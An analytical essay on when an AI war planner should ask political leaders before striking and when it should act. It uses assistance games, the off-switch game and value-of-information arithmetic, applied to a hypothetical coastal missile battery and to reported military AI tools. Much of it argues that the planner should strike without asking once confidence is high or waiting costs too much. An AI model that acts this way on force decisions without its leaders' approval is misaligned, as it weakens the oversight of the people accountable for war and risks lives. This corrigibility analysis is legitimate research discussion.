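# When an AI war planner should stop to ask political leaders and when it should act

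## AI war planners, political aims and the choice to ask

An AI war planner is an AI system that proposes, chooses or directs military operations. It works, through one or more intermediaries, for political leaders, the office-holders with authority over the use of force. The planner will often be unsure what leaders want, and in a crisis it has to choose between asking them and acting on its best guess. Suppose that during a war at sea, the planner finds a missile battery on the coast of the enemy's mainland that can hit the leaders' ships. The battery is about to move, and the planner may not find it again. The planner can strike now, but it does not know whether leaders care more about protecting their ships or about keeping the war off the enemy's mainland, because nobody has had to choose between the two before. It should strike only if protecting the ships matters more. Leaders could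 settle the question in a sentence, but they are busy, and the battery may be gone before they reply.

A human admiral could face the same choice, but software makes it more pressing because it can find such targets far faster than a handful of politicians can consider them.

### What AI does for military staffs in late 2026

The clearest example of that speed is the Maven Smart System, software from Palantir that the US military used in Operation Epic Fury, the air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes how Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield, finds the friendly unit best placed to strike a given target, and drafts a course of action for that unit, including munitions. Commanders can also request lists of targets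 by type, such as missile batteries, ranked by strategic importance. Pentagon officials quoted by Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, said that Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September, and that it helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days.

The role of Anthropic's AI model Claude is less firmly established. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That claim comes from press reports. George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) noted in March that the story relied on two unnamed sources and that the Pentagon had not clarified how it was using the model. The figures also vary between accounts. In the summary by The Decoder, a technology news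 site, the system suggested hundreds of targets and US forces struck 1,000. By contrast, eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* reports that the government submitted sworn testimony from the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, tying a rival model, xAI's Grok, to the strikes. The government did so to defend the power supply of an xAI facility in court, which gave it a reason to stress the model's importance.

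Newer tools are designed to be even faster. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which uses AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and give commanders options "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The same release states that Agent Network does not itself select or strike targets. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which leads the project, describes its scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to hitting it.

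Thunderforge comes closer to the level at which political aims matter. Defense One (2025) reported that the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office, had hired the company Scale AI to combine language models, simulations and wargames between AI agents for the US commands in the Indo-Pacific and Europe. The work includes campaign development and strategic assessment. Thunderforge's performance is hard to judge from outside. The claim that it makes planning 36% faster comes from a marketing page, Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, which offers a sponsored eBook for download. *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of defence news, attributes the number to "independent testing" by an unnamed research organisation. In that version the 36% applies only to mission analysis, an early step in planning that covers much less than the "strategic and operational planning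 time" on Scale AI's page.

A 2025 test at Nellis Air Force Base is better documented. In *The Machine Staff*, Richards and Arrington (2026) report that an AI system produced courses of action in under a minute, 97% of them viable, while human planners took about 19 minutes and 48% of their plans were viable. They also note that the vendor had cleaned and translated the data beforehand, that the exercise was a two-week sprint, and that one operator called the output an "80 percent solution". More important here, the test counted a plan as viable if it could work with the fuel and forces available, and did not assess whether any political leader would have wanted it.

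All of these tools advise staffs. A planner that interprets its leaders' aims itself and uses force on that basis is still a prospect. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign against Iran, wrote in March that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, opens its study of such systems with this statement. However, Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress human approval may not be enough to keep control. Lacey (2026), in *Humanity's Last Order*, looks further ahead, to artificial general intelligence that pushes warfare beyond the speed of human thought, so that victory depends on how well commanders have stated their intent beforehand.

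However, the prospect is less remote than the word "advise" suggests. Ranking targets by strategic importance requires a view of what the war is for. If that view is wrong, officers who work down the list will act on the error without anyone having decided to.

### Why orders leave aims open

Armed forces pass down what their leaders want as commander's intent. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), which works from Australian doctrine, quotes the definition of commander's intent as a "clear and concise expression of the operation's purpose, method and end state". It is meant to guide subordinates in place of further orders, so it leaves gaps by design, and its writer relies on the reader's judgement.

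Some of the gaps come from a lack of foresight. "Protect the fleet and keep the war from spreading" is a sensible order until a battery turns up where nobody can do both. Other gaps would remain even with perfect foresight, because leaders weigh risks they have never put into words, such as how many sailors they would stake on keeping the mainland out of the war, or what chance of a wider war they would accept to save one ship. Few politicians would write the answers down in advance, and a written answer can leak. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) similarly assumes that people in general cannot simply write down their values correctly when they give a complex AI system an objective, so the system starts out uncertain about those values.

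So a planner's instructions will not fully describe its leaders' aims, meaning what they want force to achieve and avoid, including the risks they will accept. Better drafting would help, but the instructions would still be incomplete.

### The assistance game

The AI paper *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets out a model of this predicament, now usually called an assistance game. A human and a machine share one goal, in the strict sense that both receive the same reward, but only the human knows what the goal is. The machine has to learn it as it works, by watching what the human does and by asking.

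In the notation of the paper, the reward at each step is R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). Here s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the actions of the human and the machine, and θ (theta) stands for the human's aims. Both players see s and see what the other does. Only the human sees θ. The machine starts with a probability for each possible θ and revises it after every human action, using Bayes' rule:

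new belief in θ ∝ old belief in θ × probability that a human with aims θ would have acted this way

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that there is always a best pair of strategies that depends only on this belief and the current state, so the machine doesn't need to keep the rest of the history.

The last term in the rule matters a great deal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what the machine learns from a human's action depends on the human's whole policy, that is, on what the human would have done with other aims. Suppose the planner has told leaders about the battery and has heard nothing back. Their silence is strong evidence in favour of striking if they always object quickly to strikes they dislike, but it is no evidence either way if they have not read the message. The planner therefore needs a model of how its leaders behave to interpret the silence.

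The shared reward also gives the human a reason to teach the robot. In an example from the 2016 paper, a human can make two items of office supplies, and a robot will then make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. If she were working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that sees two paperclips will conclude that she favours paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each, and the robot infers that she values them about equally, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.04 on her own items and gains 3.2 on the robot's. Leaders who say "these two matter about equally to us" are teaching in the same way, and a planner can use that statement even though it sounds like indecision.

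For years researchers could solve only very small versions of such games. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft without telling it which of more than 10^400 possible houses the player had in mind. A simulated player needed about 158 building actions with the assistant's help, compared with 200 alone, and the assistant built about a quarter of the house. Real players also needed fewer actions. An assistant trained with a more standard method built almost nothing, because most of its guesses early in training were wrong and it learned not to act.

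This is evidence that a machine can act usefully while unsure of the goal, but it applies only partly to war. The Minecraft assistant could move, place blocks and break them, but it could not ask questions, so it learned entirely from watching. When it built a wall too high, the player broke a block and the assistant learned from the correction, whereas nobody can undo a missile strike.

The model also assumes that the human knows her own aims, and the 2016 version assumes that those aims don't change. Leaders may not know how they rank ships against the mainland until someone shows them the battery. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, relax the second assumption by letting aims change from round to round. Over many rounds, their algorithms guarantee about 63% (1 − 1/e) of the reward that the best fixed pair of strategies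 would have earned. They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share in every such game unless RP = NP, an open question akin to P versus NP. The guarantee requires the sequence of aims to be fixed before play starts. If aims can shift in response to the players' actions, there are fundamental limits on what the pair can learn. War looks more like this harder case, because a sunk ship or a botched strike changes what leaders want. However, these limits describe a worst case in which an adversary chooses the aims, and leaders are not trying to defeat their own planner.

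### Doubt about facts and doubt about aims

The split between s and θ is useful even if one never solves an assistance game. A drone, a satellite or an intercepted message can help answer questions about s, such as whether the battery is real or a decoy, whether its crew has loaded the missiles, and who lives next to it. No sensor can measure whether leaders would risk a wider war to save a ship, which is a question about θ. The planner needs to ask the leaders or have good evidence of what they have wanted before.

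The worst known error of the Iran campaign was factual. On 28 February a US cruise missile strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. According to Klare, a preliminary assessment by Central Command found that intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had long since become a school. It is unclear whether AI played any role. An up-to-date map might have caught the mistake, but asking the president about his war aims would not have.

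Some questions that sound political are factual. Whether the enemy would retaliate for a strike on its mainland is a factual question, though a hard one, while leaders' willingness to accept that retaliation depends on their aims. A rough test is to imagine two leaders who have seen the same intelligence. If they could still disagree about what to do, the disagreement is about aims. This test does not always settle whom the planner should ask, because leaders sometimes have facts the planner lacks, such as the state of secret talks. One answer from them may then resolve both kinds of doubt.

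In the 2016 definition, the machine observes the state of the world and is uncertain only about θ. A real planner would be uncertain about both, and would have to work out which uncertainty is preventing a decision. Sending a drone for another pass over a battery won't help if the planner's only doubt is whether political leaders want the battery destroyed.

### Ask, act or hold

When the remaining doubt is about political aims, the planner can ask, act or hold. Asking means proposing the strike to leaders and doing as they say. Acting means striking on its best guess about those aims. Holding means taking no new military action while the chance to strike remains open or lapses. These choices correspond to the machine's three moves in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' off-switch game, a very small assistance game in which the machine can propose an action and wait, act immediately, or stand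 down.

A planner in the game always gets an answer, but one on the coast may not, so even if it asks, it needs to know what it will do if the battery starts to move before anyone reads the question. Holding also makes a choice on the leaders' behalf. If the planner holds, and the battery drives off and sinks a ship the next day, the planner will have put the mainland ahead of the fleet, just as a strike would have put the fleet first.

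## How much an answer from leaders is worth

An answer from leaders is worth something to the planner only if it can change what the planner does. It is very valuable, for example, if it stops the planner from starting a wider war that nobody wanted.

Decision theorists call this gain the value of information:

value of information = Σ_y P(y) × max_a E[U(a, θ) | y] − max_a E[U(a, θ)]

As before, θ stands for leaders' aims. An action open to the planner is a, a possible answer from leaders is y, and U(a, θ) is how good action a is for leaders with aims θ. The last term is the value of choosing now, which is the expected value of the action that looks best on the planner's present beliefs. The first term is the expected value of choosing after an answer. To calculate it, the planner works out how each possible answer would change its beliefs and how much the best action would then be worth,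 and weights each result by the chance of getting that answer. The first term minus the last is how much the planner should expect an answer to be worth. It should ask when this is larger than c, the loss from asking.

### The missile battery in numbers

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a strike on the battery is worth +60 if leaders care most about protecting their ships, and −140 if they care most about keeping the war off the mainland. Holding is the baseline, worth 0 in both cases, because the 60 already includes the harm the battery might do to the ships if the planner leaves it alone. In this example, an unwanted strike does more than twice as much harm as a wanted strike does good.

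Let p be the planner's probability that leaders put their ships first. The expected value of striking is 60p − 140(1 − p), or 200p − 140, which is positive only when p is above 0.7. A planner with no way to ask should strike above that point and hold below it.

Now suppose that leaders' past decisions have brought the planner to p = 0.8. On its best guess, striking without asking is worth 20. If it asks and gets a correct answer, it has an 80% chance of striking and gaining 60 and a 20% chance of holding and gaining nothing, for an average of 48. Asking is therefore worth 48 − 20 = 28, which is more than the value of striking without asking.

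A quicker way to get the same number is to count only the cases where the planner would otherwise have been wrong, since an answer helps only in those. Above p = 0.7 the planner would strike, with a 1 − p chance of doing 140 worth of harm, so an answer is worth 140(1 − p). At p = 0.8 that is 0.2 × 140 = 28. Below 0.7 the planner would hold, with a chance p of missing a gain of 60, so an answer is worth 60p. The two formulas give the same value at p = 0.7, where an answer is worth 42, its maximum.

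| Probability that leaders put ships first (p) | Value of striking unasked | Best choice now | Value after a correct answer | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −100 | Hold (0) | 12 | 12 |
| 0.5 | −40 | Hold (0) | 30 | 30 |
| 0.7 | 0 | Either (0) | 42 | 42 |
| 0.8 | 20 | Strike (20) | 48 | 28 |
| 0.9 | 40 | Strike (40) | 54 | 14 |
| 0.95 | 50 | Strike (50) | 57 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 58 | Strike (58) | 59.4 | 1.4 |

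An answer is worth most at p = 0.7, where the planner has no good option because striking and holding look equally poor. It is worth less at p = 0.5, where the planner is most uncertain about what leaders want, because holding is fairly safe there. The planner is equally uncertain at 0.4 and 0.6, but an answer is worth 24 at 0.4 and 36 at 0.6.

This counts against the popular rule that AI assistants should ask whatever would reduce uncertainty the most. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compared that rule with REVOIR, an assistant that estimates the value of information instead. On ambiguous factual questions, two assistants that aimed to reduce uncertainty were about as accurate as REVOIR, but with one of the language models they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

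### Questions that cannot change the decision

If the same action would be best after every possible answer, the formula gives a value of zero, even when the planner would learn something from the answer.

Suppose the planner is at p = 0.8 and can reach only an aide, who can describe the mood in cabinet but can't speak for it. The planner expects a one-in-three chance that the aide's account will raise p to 0.9 and a two-in-three chance that it will lower p to 0.75. Either account would change p, but the planner would strike in both cases and the average value of striking would still be 20, so the conversation is worth nothing. If the account instead had a three-in-four chance of raising p to 0.9 and a one-in-four chance of lowering it to 0.5, the conversation would be worth 10, because the planner would hold at 0.5.

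Even a fact that matters a great deal may not be worth asking about. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces planning tasks in which a person knows facts that the AI's records lack. One task is to blend sweets for profit. The best blend earns $2,800 at today's prices. It would earn $3,250 if glucose syrup were still at its recorded price, or $5,110 if maltose were still at its recorded price. Both price changes hurt the business, but only the maltose change affects which blend is best, so the planner has no reason to ask about the syrup. Similarly, leaders may care enormously about how the public would react to the loss of a ship, but the planner needn't ask about it if a strike is the best choice whatever they answer.

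The value of a question also depends on what the planner already knows. In one of Tang and colleagues' tasks, the planner arranges door-to-door rides, and an unwritten rule limits each ride to 25 minutes. Learning this rule doesn't change the best plan for a planner that knows only the records, but it does for one that also knows the day's other changes.

A planner that considers one question at a time can underestimate the value of asking. Suppose leaders would want the strike only if they put their ships first and also accept the risk to neutral vessels in a nearby port. The planner gives each condition an independent 50% chance. A yes to either question alone raises the chance that leaders want the strike to 0.5, which is still below the 0.7 needed to strike. The planner would hold whatever the answer, so each question on its own is worth nothing. But asking both is worth 15, because there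 is a one-in-four chance that both answers are yes and the strike gains 60. A planner that looks only one question ahead would ask neither. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that REVOIR has this limitation, since calculating the value of whole sequences of questions takes far more work.

For the battery, the planner can solve this by asking leaders whether they want this strike. That one question covers both conditions and any others the planner hasn't thought of, which is a good reason to propose a particular action rather than ask leaders about their priorities. Leaders can also give permission by approving a proposal. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a framework for assistants that act without being told to, lists authorisation, beliefs and the value of later actions as things an answer can change, and a question that changes none of them is not worth asking. The numbers for the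 battery leave out permission, so they will understate the value of asking wherever the planner needs permission to act.

### Why a fixed confidence threshold fails

A rule such as "ask whenever you are less than 90% sure" does not account for what happens when the planner is wrong. It would be easier to give the planner, though, and officers could understand it and lawyers could check it.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives an example of how much asking can be worth. An AI assistant is considering booking an expensive hotel for its user, Alice. It estimates that the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking her first is worth 40.5, half a point more, because there is a 90% chance that she approves, in which case the booking is worth 45 on average.

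As in Alice's booking, a planner that is 90% sure about the battery expects to gain 40 by acting at once. But asking is worth 14 here, 28 times as much as in the booking, because an unwanted strike means a loss of 140, while Alice loses 5 on average from a bad booking. A 90% confidence threshold would treat the two cases alike.

The formula gives a threshold for a single kind of decision. If an unwanted strike does 140 units of harm and asking does 7, the planner should strike without asking only when p is above 0.95, because 140 × 0.05 = 7. The threshold rises with the harm an unwanted strike would do. If that harm were 1,400, p would have to be above 0.995, and if it were 14, above 0.5. A threshold that suits strikes on coastal batteries would be far too lax for strikes near a nuclear site and would waste leaders' time on routine patrols.

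### The off-switch game

In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human can stop the machine's action only if the machine proposes it first. As in any assistance game, only she knows what the action is worth to her (U, which may be negative), and both players receive the same payoff:

| Machine's move | Human would stop it | Human would let it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Propose the action and wait | 0 | U |
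| Act at once | U | U |
| Stand down | 0 | 0 |

The human's preference makes a difference only in the top row. In the other two, the machine has already settled the matter.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the human rational if she allows the action whenever U is zero or more and stops it otherwise. Their Theorem 1 concerns Δ, the amount by which proposing beats the better of the other two moves:

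Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0) }

With a rational human, Δ is never negative. If the machine assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U, Δ is strictly positive, so the machine does better by deferring to her decision, even if it calculates that she will almost certainly approve.

The battery is a case of this game. With p = 0.8, the first term is 60 × 0.8 = 48, the benefit the planner would forgo by standing down. The second is 140 × 0.2 = 28, the harm it would risk by striking at once. Striking at once is the better of those two moves, and proposing gains 28 over it, the same figure the value-of-information formula gave. The game also works when U has more than two possible values. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, solved it for any belief the machine might hold, and showed that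 the machine can average the good outcomes and the bad outcomes separately and use those two averages. So the 60 can be the average of a range of good outcomes, from those that would mildly please leaders to those that would delight them.

The planner gains from asking only because the leaders' decisions are linked to what they want. If leaders at p = 0.8 tossed a coin over every proposal, proposing the strike would be worth 10, and the planner would do better to strike at once, which is worth 20. Theorem 1 assumes that the human never makes a mistake, while real leaders are somewhere between that and a coin toss.

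AI safety researchers took an interest in the game because it shows why a machine might leave its own off switch alone. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could then no longer pursue that goal. But if the machine is unsure what the human wants, her reaching for the switch is evidence that it was about to do something bad for her.

### Good's theorem

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their reasoning as exactly analogous to a result about information that the statistician I. J. Good proved in a 1967 paper. In Good's setting, someone must choose among several actions and can first make an observation without giving anything up. He showed that the expected value of observing and then choosing is never lower than that of choosing straight away.

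Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof step by step. It depends on one inequality. Let g(k, j) be the contribution of action j when the observation has result k, weighted by the probability of that result. Then

Σ_k max_j g(k, j) ≥ max_j Σ_k g(k, j)

On the left, the chooser picks the best action for each result and adds up the contributions, while on the right, the chooser must pick one action for all results. The left side can't be smaller, because someone who sees the result can still choose the action that looked best beforehand. For example, a planner that favours striking can ask, ignore the reply and strike, and be no worse off than if it hadn't asked. The two sides are equal only if a single action is best after every result, in which case the question is useless.

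The idea is older than Good's paper. Torsell finds a version of it in a 1931 article by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and the philosopher Frank Ramsey had proved one in an unpublished note in the 1920s.

Skyrms draws the theorem as a graph in *The Value of Knowledge*, and the battery example can be drawn the same way. The value of the planner's best choice, plotted against p, is flat at zero up to p = 0.7, above which striking has positive expected value, and then rises to 60 at p = 1. A straight line from zero at p = 0 to 60 at p = 1 shows the value of choosing after a correct answer. The gap between the two lines is the value of asking. It is zero at p = 0 and p = 1, where the planner already knows the answer, and widest at p = 0.7.

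Good's theorem assumes that an observation is free and that making it doesn't change the options or their value. Skyrms illustrates the second condition with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello makes sure a match is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. Asking leaders a question can also change the options, because if the enemy intercepts the message, the battery will move. The theorem also assumes that the chooser maximises expected value and is certain to revise its beliefs correctly, which Neth disputes for real AI systems.

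### Asking is never quite free

Theorem 1 guarantees that deferring brings some gain when the machine is unsure what a rational human wants, but the gain may be small. Freedman and Gleave (2022) point out in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* that the result therefore relies on feedback taking no time or effort. (CIRL is the original name for assistance games, and a corrigible machine is one that lets people correct it or switch it off.) In reality, the human has to listen to each proposal and think about it while the machine waits. They imagine a household robot that asks whether it should shut off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. It would probably never do anything its owner disliked, but it would be practically useless. They conclude that the best machine will sometimes take an action of uncertain value without asking.

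Freedman and Gleave argue this in words, but we can prove it with arithmetic in the battery example. When the planner leans towards striking, asking is worth 140(1 − p). For any positive penalty c for asking, that value falls below c once p is above 1 − c/140, and the planner should then strike without asking. If c is 1, this happens when p is above about 99.3%, and if c is 0.01, when p is above about 99.993%. A smaller penalty narrows this range, but only a penalty of zero removes it. Similarly, the planner should hold without asking when p is below c/60. If c is above 42, it should never ask.

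At p = 0.8, the planner should act without asking only if c, the cost of asking, exceeds 28, which is nearly half the value of a wanted strike. A minute of a president's attention would seldom amount to that much, but losing the target while waiting for a reply easily could.

Freedman and Gleave do not consider a machine out of control just because it acts without asking, since it will still stop when someone tells it to. That offers some reassurance if people have time to tell it. In one version of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' tests, the user could correct the assistant after it acted. REVOIR then asked fewer questions, and the combined number of questions and corrections was also lower, because acting had become another way to find out what the user wanted. The other methods they compared did not adapt in this way.

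An answer from leaders is worth less when they can reverse the action. Suppose the planner proposes sending a frigate closer to the coast. Leaders gain 60 if they want this, as before, but lose only 5 if they don't, because they can call the ship back. At p = 0.8, sailing first is worth 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 5 = 47 and asking first is worth 48, so the answer is worth 1 instead of 28. A planner could therefore reasonably move ships without asking but still ask before it fires a missile, even if it were equally sure of leaders' wishes in both cases.

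### A test with language models

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turned the formula into a working method for AI assistants in January 2026. The method uses a language model to estimate each quantity, and runs as follows:

1. The model reads the user's request and gives a probability to each thing the user might want.
2. It drafts a few candidate questions with a limited set of answers, such as yes or no.
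3. It works out the expected value of the best action on its present beliefs.
4. For each question, it predicts how likely each answer is, revises its beliefs as if it had received that answer, and finds the value of the best action it could then take. It averages these values over the answers.
5. It subtracts the value of acting now, and then the cost of asking.
6. If the best question still has a positive value, it asks that question, updates its beliefs on the real answer and starts again. Otherwise it acts.

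Dong and colleagues tested this on four tasks, using two language models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the first, the assistant had to guess which of 100 animals someone had in mind. In the second, it had to choose among 15 diseases, starting from real conversations between doctors and patients. In the third, it saw a traveller's last five flight choices and had to predict which of three new flights the traveller would prefer. In the fourth, it shopped online from requests with details such as size or colour removed.

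They compared the method with four simpler policies: never ask, ask a fixed number of questions, let the model decide when to ask, and ask until the model's stated confidence passes a threshold. They tried several values for the number of questions and for the threshold, and kept the best of each.

By their count, the method matched or beat the best of these tuned rivals in 18 of 20 conditions. The count must treat some slightly lower scores as matches. For instance, when the penalty per question was only 0.01, GPT-4.1 scored 14.14 with the method on the combined animal and disease game, and 14.40 when it asked 20 questions about every animal and 10 about every disease. This roughly fits Good's theorem, since questions with almost no penalty are nearly always worth asking. The clearest success was with flights, where the method earned the same reward as a policy of always asking four questions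 but asked only about 1.5 on average.

The method's largest gain over its best rival was 1.36 utility points. It scored 5.01 against 3.65 using Gemini on the combined game, with 0.05 deducted per question. The published scores work out as ten animal games plus one diagnosis, so the maximum was 20 before deductions. However, the paper's fuller results for the same model, game and deduction give 4.05 against 3.79, a gain of 0.26, which makes the larger gain look less secure.

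The paper describes the gain as one for high-cost settings, but it came at a cost of 0.05, the middle of the five tested. At the two highest costs, 0.10 and 0.20, the method scored 0.90 and 0.96 below the best rival. The best policy at 0.20 was never to ask, which scored 0, while the method scored −0.96. The method could always have chosen not to ask, so to do worse than that on average, it must have overestimated the value of its questions. A likely reason is that the models' probabilities were inaccurate, and Dong and colleagues found them less accurate for diseases than for animals.

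One pair of games in the paper shows why the method could work better than a confidence threshold. In the animal game, the method stopped after eight questions, when the model was only 55% sure of its guess, and the guess was right. A rule that required 90% confidence took 17 questions to reach the same answer. In the patient game, the 90% rule stopped after nine questions with the wrong diagnosis, while the method asked 13 and reached the right one. A single pair of games is little evidence of how often this happens, but the formula implies this pattern when one guess matters much more than the other.

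### Who could set the values in a war

Dong and colleagues decided which guess mattered more by setting a correct animal at 1 point and a correct diagnosis at 10. They also chose the penalty for asking a question. They call the method parameter-free, which is true only if those numbers don't count as parameters. Few people would object to such numbers in a parlour game, but the 60 and the 140 for the battery amount to a political judgement about how many sailors to risk for a smaller war.

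It is hard to think of anyone well placed to set the numbers the planner would use to compare two outcomes. Leaders have the authority, but they have usually not compared the outcomes themselves, which is why the planner needs to ask. Military staffs or the system's engineers could set the numbers, but then unelected people would be ranking war aims. The planner could try to infer the numbers from leaders' past decisions, but the numbers are part of what it is unsure about, and a mistake in them would affect its judgement of when to ask as well as when to strike.

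The planner also has to measure the gain of 60 to leaders who put ships first on the same scale as the loss of 140 to leaders who put the mainland first. The decision theory behind Good's theorem doesn't supply that scale. As Torsell explains, a consistent person's choices fix their utilities only up to the choice of a zero point and a unit. By watching leaders with one set of aims, the planner could learn that they prefer the strike to holding, and by how much compared with other operations, but not how their gain compares with the loss to leaders with different aims. This comparison matters because if the 60 were 120, the planner's break-even point would fall from 0.7 to about 0.54.

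One way around this is to ask leaders in advance how sure the planner should be, before striking the mainland, that they put ships first, if it couldn't reach them to ask. An answer of 70% fixes the ratio of the harm to the benefit at seven to three, which is all that the choice between striking and holding requires. If they add that it should be 95% sure before it strikes without asking when it could reach them, they imply that an unwanted strike is 20 times as bad as having to ask. Politicians may not have reliable intuitions about such percentages, but they can argue about them, which they could hardly do with a bare "−140".

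If a planner doesn't trust any probability estimate, including its own, it could consider the worst case instead. Tang and colleagues do this by valuing a missing fact at the loss that the safest plan could still incur without it. For the battery, the safest plan is to hold, which at worst forgoes 60, whereas striking could lose 140. By this measure the question is worth 60 whatever p is, so the planner would ask more often than the formula recommends, and would hold whenever it couldn't ask.

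The exact numbers often don't matter. If p = 0.8 and asking does 5 worth of harm, the planner should ask when an unwanted strike would do more than 25 worth of harm and a wanted one more than about 6 worth of good. The figures of 140 and 60 could therefore be several times too high without changing the decision. There is much less room for error when asking does more harm. If asking does 25 worth of harm, the planner should ask if it estimates the harm of an unwanted strike at 140, but strike without asking if it estimates 120.

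## What waiting costs when minutes count

So far the loss from asking, c, has been a single number, but for the battery it has two parts. The attention loss comes from taking leaders' time away from other matters, and here it is 4. The delay loss is the average loss from waiting for an answer, which depends on how quickly leaders reply and how soon the battery leaves.

### The battery's decision window

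The decision window is the time during which an action is still possible or useful. The planner will seldom know exactly when the window closes, but it may be able to estimate the odds. Suppose the chance that the battery is still there after t minutes is e^(−t/10). The battery then stays for ten minutes on average and has a little under a 10% chance of leaving in any one minute. Once it has gone, the planner gets 0, the same as if it had held.

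At p = 0.8, asking was worth 48 on average when a correct answer came instantly. If the answer takes t minutes, asking is worth

48 × e^(−t/10) − 4

whereas striking at once is worth 20. The two are equal when the battery has a 50% chance of still being there, which is after about 6.9 minutes. The planner should ask if it expects a reply sooner than that, and otherwise strike. At p = 0.95, striking at once is worth 50 and even an instant answer would bring only 57, so asking pays only if the reply comes within about 32 seconds.

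The result is very different at p = 0.6, where the planner would hold if it couldn't ask. It loses nothing by waiting for a reply, because it would be holding anyway. Asking is worth 36 × e^(−t/10) − 4, which stays above zero for about 22 minutes. By then there is only a one-in-nine chance that the battery is still there, so the expected benefit of asking only just offsets the interruption.

| Probability that leaders put ships first (p) | Best choice without asking | Longest wait for which asking pays |
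|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Hold | 11 minutes |
| 0.5 | Hold | 20 minutes |
| 0.6 | Hold | 22 minutes |
| 0.7 | Either | 23.5 minutes |
| 0.8 | Strike | 6.9 minutes |
| 0.9 | Strike | 2 minutes |
| 0.95 | Strike | 32 seconds |
| 0.99 | Strike | None, because the answer is worth less than the interruption |

Time pressure is therefore a reason to skip asking mainly when the planner would act if it couldn't ask. A planner at p = 0.6 should hold if time runs out, so it can't use a shortage of time to justify a strike.

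Leaders' reply times will also vary. If a pending reply is equally likely to arrive in any minute and takes ten minutes on average, the battery has a 50% chance of still being there when the reply comes. If every reply took exactly ten minutes, the chance would be only 37%. So at p = 0.8 the planner can ask leaders whose replies average up to ten minutes, as long as some come much faster.

### The president's few minutes

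The best-documented case of a leader with almost no time is a US president who hears that Russian missiles are on their way. The United States keeps the option of firing its land-based missiles before the incoming ones destroy them in their silos, which planners call launch under attack. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, puts the flight time at 30 minutes from the other side of the planet and 15 from a submarine closer in. Blair once served as a missile launch officer. His account, together with the one that Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019), in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, prepared for Congress, gives roughly this sequence:

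1. Detection. Satellites and radars pick up the missiles. The system treats a warning as a viable threat only if two independent sources that work on different physical principles agree, such as an infrared satellite and a radar.
2. Assessment. Analysts judge whether the attack is real, partly from the state of international relations, and officials hold a conference about it.
3. Briefing. The head of US Strategic Command describes the president's options and their consequences. In some high-threat situations this may take as little as 30 seconds.
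4. Decision. In the same situations, the president may then have six minutes or less to deliberate and decide.
5. Transmission. The president proves his identity with a code, which takes seconds. The Pentagon's war room then takes a couple of minutes to send the order, and the crews underground need a little more than a minute to complete their launch checklist.

Published estimates of how long the president would have to decide vary widely. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, gives him two to three minutes at best. *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* gives him fewer than ten. Brown, a researcher at the same centre as Lewis, quotes a 2012 report by the disarmament group Global Zero that gives him at most twelve.

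The president gets whatever time the other steps leave. By Blair's account, up to 400 missiles could leave their silos within five minutes of the order, so about 25 of the 30 minutes remain for everything before the order. If detection, assessment and briefing take 13 of those minutes, the president has 12, and if they take 22, he has three. Modest differences in estimates of the earlier steps can therefore change the estimate of the president's time fourfold. The real durations are not public, and Chambers and colleagues say only that the window would be "a limited number of minutes".

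The estimates also describe different attacks. If a submarine's missiles are 15 minutes away, then by the same arithmetic all the steps before the order must fit into ten minutes. This may help explain why Blair told The Japan Times (2017) that the maximum was ten minutes for an attack by long-range missiles, but a few months later wrote of six or less in some high-threat situations. However, Lewis's three minutes and Global Zero's twelve can't both be right about the same attack, because both are upper limits for the president's time.

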